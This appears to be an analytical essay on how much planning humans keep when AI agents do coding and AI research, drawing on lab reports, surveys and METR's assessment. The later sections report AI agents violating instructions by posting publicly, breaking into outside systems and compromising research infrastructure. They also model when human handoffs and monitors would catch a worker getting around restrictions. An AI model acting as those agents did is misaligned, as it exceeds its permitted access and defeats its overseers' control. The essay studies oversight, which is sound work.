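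Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its commands as closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, as did 67% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance.

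Anthropic argues that governments should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic has an interest in avoiding such a requirement, but the test with dangerous commands supports its argument. Rules could instead focus on the few actions that are hard to undo. In a sample of nearly a million actions through Anthropic's API, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer).

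A firm can also drop most permission prompts and still keep a human planner. The planner of the booking system doesn't need to approve each command the worker uses to import the records, as long as the worker returns to her before starting the next subgoal. Human planning therefore doesn't require the time that developers spend on permission prompts.

### When the person plans in name only

Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed a scale of agent autonomy in 2025 that names each level after the person's role:

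| Level | Person's role | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and makes the decisions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the agent |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Decides only when the agent needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | Watches and can stop the agent |

The planner of the booking system is an operator when she chooses a subgoal but more like an observer while the worker imports the records, so one level can't describe the whole arrangement. Wu and colleagues tried the scale in a pilot survey, but switched to a simple rating from close supervision to independent work because people found the scale hard to interpret. On that rating, 34% of developers gave agents high autonomy in planning, the lowest share for any of 11 activities, compared with 53% in testing.

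The main objection to counting such people as planners is that an operator can become an approver while keeping the same job title. Suppose an AI system drafts all 20 subgoals and she nearly always accepts them. The AI system is then doing the planning, and any long-term aims it has can shape the plan. The project still waits for her at every handoff, but the firm gets little of the safety that a human planner would provide.

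In the logs, people seem to take plans more seriously than commands. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. If every new draft had the same chance of rejection, a plan would go through about 1.6 drafts on average (1/0.61).

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and classify each as made by the user or by Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each instruction led to about 10 actions on average, but about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, so people who hand over most of the planning also tend to hand over more work at a time.

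These figures make it unlikely that most users leave the actual planning to the AI, but they don't show how well users plan. A user may reject a plan over a minor detail. Counting decisions gives the choice of a button's colour as much weight as the choice of whether patients can cancel online. People may also reject the wrong plans, since participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* trusted flawed plans about as readily as good ones.

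Even a planner who accepts almost everything can be valuable if her few changes matter a great deal. She might approve 19 of the AI system's 20 subgoals and add online cancellation to the other, which could be worth more to the clinics than any change to the order of the work. Suppose a share r of draft plans contain a serious fault, she catches and corrects such a fault with probability f, and each one she catches saves D hours. If she never spoils a good plan, reading a draft for t hours is worthwhile when

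r × f × D > t

Suppose one draft in 50 has a serious fault, the planner catches half of these faults, and reading a draft takes her five minutes. Reading the drafts then saves time if a fault would waste more than about 8 hours. If she catches only 13.6% of the faults, as the testers did with dangerous commands, each would have to waste more than about 31 hours. We can't tell from her approval rate how many she catches, because a planner who accepts 98% of drafts may be rejecting every bad one or a few at random.

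There is some evidence that the person's knowledge of the task matters. In the same 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that novices had verified success 15% of the time, while people with at least intermediate knowledge did 28% to 33% of the time on similar work. Experts also got about 12 actions from each instruction, compared with five for novices. But AI models rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and a user may look more expert when the work goes well.

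Researchers could measure f by repeating the dangerous-command test with plans instead of commands. They would give experienced planners a series of AI drafts, put serious faults in a few of them, and record which ones the planners corrected. They could then measure the value of the corrections by carrying out the AI's original plan and the person's edited version on separate copies of the same project. Waiting for rare corrections would be worthwhile if a few edits accounted for most of the difference in results, but would only add delay if the original plans did just as well.

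Ordinary logs can't replace that experiment, because they don't show what would have happened under a plan the person rejected. But they could show how often people change a plan and what kinds of changes they make. *AgentLogs* (2026) collects logs of agents working on real GitHub tasks, which earlier collections of agents' pull requests left out. Nearly all of its sessions come from GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, so researchers would need similar logs from other agents to see whether people supervise those agents the same way.

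## AI laboratories' reports on their own research and engineering

OpenAI and Anthropic use their newest models for their own research, often before customers can buy them. In September 2026, both companies published figures on how much of that work the models do. Nobody has audited these figures, and both companies have a financial interest in them because they sell the models. Most of the figures cover how long agents run and how often people step in, and only a few cover who chooses the subgoals.

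### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. This is close to the arrangement with a human planner, though the subgoals can be ones that would take a person much longer than two hours. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

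By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Six hours spent on a dead end add as much to the total as six hours spent solving the problem.

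OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a list of more than sixty research tasks from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text. This fits OpenAI's claim that people do the planning, but the amount of text is a poor measure of who plans, because a decision to abandon a line of research can take one sentence, while the code for a single experiment may take thousands of words.

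The agents seem to have reduced the time researchers spend waiting for help with broken experiments. Several teams held office hours to provide this help, but attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also ran more experiments per person than before, although OpenAI notes that its computing power grew considerably over the same period.

### How much did human help contribute?

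OpenAI had an AI classifier estimate how long each agent's task would take a person and judge whether the agent had succeeded. Among successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours, over half involved at least one human intervention. The technology writer Ramez Naam read the results as showing an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes without human help.

Naam's 15-minute figure requires a success rate of 80%, whereas OpenAI's eight-hour figure leaves out failures, so the 32-fold ratio between them doesn't measure how much human direction lengthens the tasks agents can do. Agents working alone may also finish some long tasks. If they fail at a constant rate, an 80% horizon of 15 minutes implies a success rate of about 3% on four-hour tasks. With the falling failure rate that Hamilton fitted to METR's data, it implies about 31%.

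Suppose researchers give agents 100 of these longer tasks and 60 succeed, 32 of them after an intervention. The interventions more than doubled the number of successes, from 28 to 60, if all 32 tasks would otherwise have failed, but added none if all 32 would have succeeded anyway. OpenAI's figure isn't enough to determine where the actual effect lies between these extremes. OpenAI believes that agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex tasks.

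An intervention also doesn't have to involve planning. A researcher might choose a different next experiment, or she might only tell the agent where to find a file. OpenAI doesn't separate the two, but Claude Code users interrupt much more often to supply information or a correction than to change what they want. An agent that set its own subgoals could still get that kind of help. On the other hand, OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably include much of the open-ended research where a human planner can help most.

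### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic reported its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It rates its research work on Epoch AI's scale of automation, which runs from AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes four of the levels:

| Level | What the AI system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | All the work |
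| AL3 ("collaborates") | Large parts of a task | Direct it closely |
| AL4 ("leads") | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt | Supervise |
| AL5 | Finds a problem, decides what to do about it, then tests and deploys a solution | Nothing |

Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so Claude collaborated on at least 64%. Anthropic's own models made the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages.

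Moving from AL3 to AL4 means handing over larger subgoals. The clinics' booking system would be roughly at AL3 if the planner chose all 20 subgoals, and at AL4 if she described the whole system in one prompt and supervised while Claude divided up the work. So people seem to plan only at the level of whole tasks in about a quarter of Anthropic's research work. The 26% doesn't show whether that work went better or faster as a result, or how important it was, since the few decisions that determine the next model could all be in the remaining 74%.

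About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. At the booking system's fan-out of 1.8 agents per planner, keeping that many busy would take nearly 17,000 human planners at every hour of the day. Anthropic instead reviews the agents' work, almost entirely by machine. An automated monitor checks each action before it happens. According to Mint, it examined over a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

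### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

A firm that uses more AI doesn't necessarily make faster progress. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a public report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic found that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the same card gives an estimate of at least a 1.5-times speed-up. Both findings can be true, because a speed-up can be at least 1.5 times and still be less than double.

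For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, METR spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining Anthropic's internal data and conducted about 15 staff interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, improvement was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

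This doesn't clearly contradict the system card. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR also had results from newer, unreleased models. The uncertainty is too large to tell whether AI alone more than doubled the pace. The index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

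METR's assessment is the closest thing to an outside check on the laboratories' claims, but other people can't verify it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. METR published its assessment just before Anthropic planned to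 sell shares to the public.

Staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people, not from AI working fully on its own. If so, a laboratory can roughly double its pace while people keep directing the research, but this doesn't show how much faster it would go if AI systems set the direction.

Anthropic's staff believe that AI has helped them far more than this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, people using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, had already warned that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. For example, the developers in METR's first trial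 believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

But even if the staff are right, they could be 12 times as productive while the company's progress is only 1.8 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, this would happen if staff effort originally took about half of the time and the other half did not speed up. The slow half would then take more than 90% of the new, shorter total. It could include waiting for long experiments to finish, which an AI planner could reduce only by choosing fewer or shorter experiments. It could also include human review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June 2026.

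### Who picks the better next step?

Anthropic's June report, *When AI builds itself*, compared the next steps that people chose in research sessions with those its models would have chosen. According to a summary by gentic.news, the best model's choice was better than the person's 51% of the time in November 2025, and a newer model's choice was better 64% of the time in April 2026.

At 64%, a planner who always chose her own next step would make the worse choice in nearly two cases out of three. She would do better to let the model choose, and better still if she could tell when her own idea was better. But the 64% figure depends on how well anyone can judge which step is better. Si and colleagues found that experts overrated AI-generated research ideas until other researchers had carried them out. A judge who only reads two proposed steps might make the same mistake.

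Choosing a single step also assumes that the project's direction is already set. Anthropic says people are still better at judging which problems matter and when an approach has reached a dead end. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents likewise gave up on promising approaches too early or settled on one too soon. The case for letting a model choose the research programme is therefore much weaker than the case for letting it choose the next experiment, which is already fairly strong.

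### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

Engineering offers a more extreme example of large subgoals. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Anthropic bought the project in 2025. In July 2026, he described how AI agents had *ported* Bun, meaning they rewrote it in another form while keeping its behaviour the same. The agents ported 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, using about 50 workflows, or automated sequences of tasks, with one engineer supervising.

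A developer porting 500 lines a day would need more than four years for the whole job. At that rate, each workflow would contain about 21 days of skilled work, compared with two hours for each of the booking system's subgoals. The supervising engineer can't have read all the code closely, because doing so in 11 eight-hour days would have required reading about 100 lines a minute without a break.

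A port doesn't depend on that kind of reading, because the old program already shows what the new one should do. An engineer can run both versions on the same input and compare the results, and many of the old tests still apply. When a computer does the checking, the planner's time no longer grows with the size of the subgoal, and the agents can correct many of their mistakes without waiting for her. Much of the work can also run in parallel, with each agent translating a different file.

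The planning was also unusually easy, because the existing program had already established what users wanted. In the formula V × q × e, the old version supplied most of q, and the agents mainly had to raise e. The supervising engineer could concentrate on how to divide the work and what to do when a test failed.

Few projects have these advantages. In the booking system, importing the old appointments resembles a port, because a program can compare every record before and after. But the clinics have no old online system from which agents could learn that patients need to cancel appointments or ask for an interpreter. If the clinics gave agents 11 days and very large subgoals, they might get a polished system with the same omissions.

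Even a port can contain faults that the tests miss, such as slow performance or a security hole. If one fault in every 10,000 lines escaped the tests, a program of this size would have about 54 undetected faults. People might also find it harder to maintain code that nobody has read. A laboratory is also more likely to publicise a port that worked than one it abandoned. One success shows that a person can supervise very large subgoals under good conditions, but not how often such attempts succeed.

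### When a long task goes wrong

Larger subgoals give a worker more time to do something harmful before anyone checks on it. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a model designed to work for long periods had violated its instructions by posting publicly.

Smaller steps set by a person might have prevented this, but only if the model showed signs of what it was about to do. A handoff has to come after the first sign and before the post. Suppose the first sign appears x minutes beforehand and the worker returns to the planner every m minutes. If the timing is random and x is no larger than m, the chance that a handoff falls between the two is

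x/m

Suppose a worker starts looking for a way around a restriction five minutes before it posts. The chance that the planner checks its work in those five minutes is about 42% with the booking system's 12-minute stretches of machine work, and about 2% with four-hour stretches. If she notices what the worker is doing in half of those checks, she prevents about 21% of such posts with the short stretches and 1% with the long ones. If the worker posts as soon as the idea comes up, the size of the subgoal makes no difference.

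Smaller subgoals could also reduce a worker's temptation to get around obstacles. A worker told to finish a long project has a reason to do so, while one told to run a single test can just report that something blocked it. Short-horizon training should strengthen this effect, unless posting would improve the result of the current step.

Blocking access to public websites would protect more directly and would not require more handoffs. It works even if the model gives no warning, as long as the model can't find a way around the block. A firm can't assume the block will hold, because agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems in 2026. Short subgoals are therefore most useful as a backup to limits on what the worker can reach.

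Failures of this kind also delay work, which comparisons of speed usually leave out. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, and later brought it back with more restrictions. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In the booking system, having a person choose the subgoals added about an hour and a half. If a firm saved that time on every project by letting AI plan, one two-week stop would cancel the savings from about 50 projects. This favours human planners only if they would have prevented the incident, which OpenAI's account does not establish.

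The loss may also be smaller than the length of a pause suggests. In August, OpenAI placed further restrictions on Astra, its most capable model at the time, because of the model's possible hacking abilities. In the following week, researchers used 59.2% less computing power for experiments with Astra-class models. They moved most of that computing power to other models, so the total across those experiments fell by only about 2%. OpenAI has not shown whether the new experiments were as valuable as the ones they replaced.
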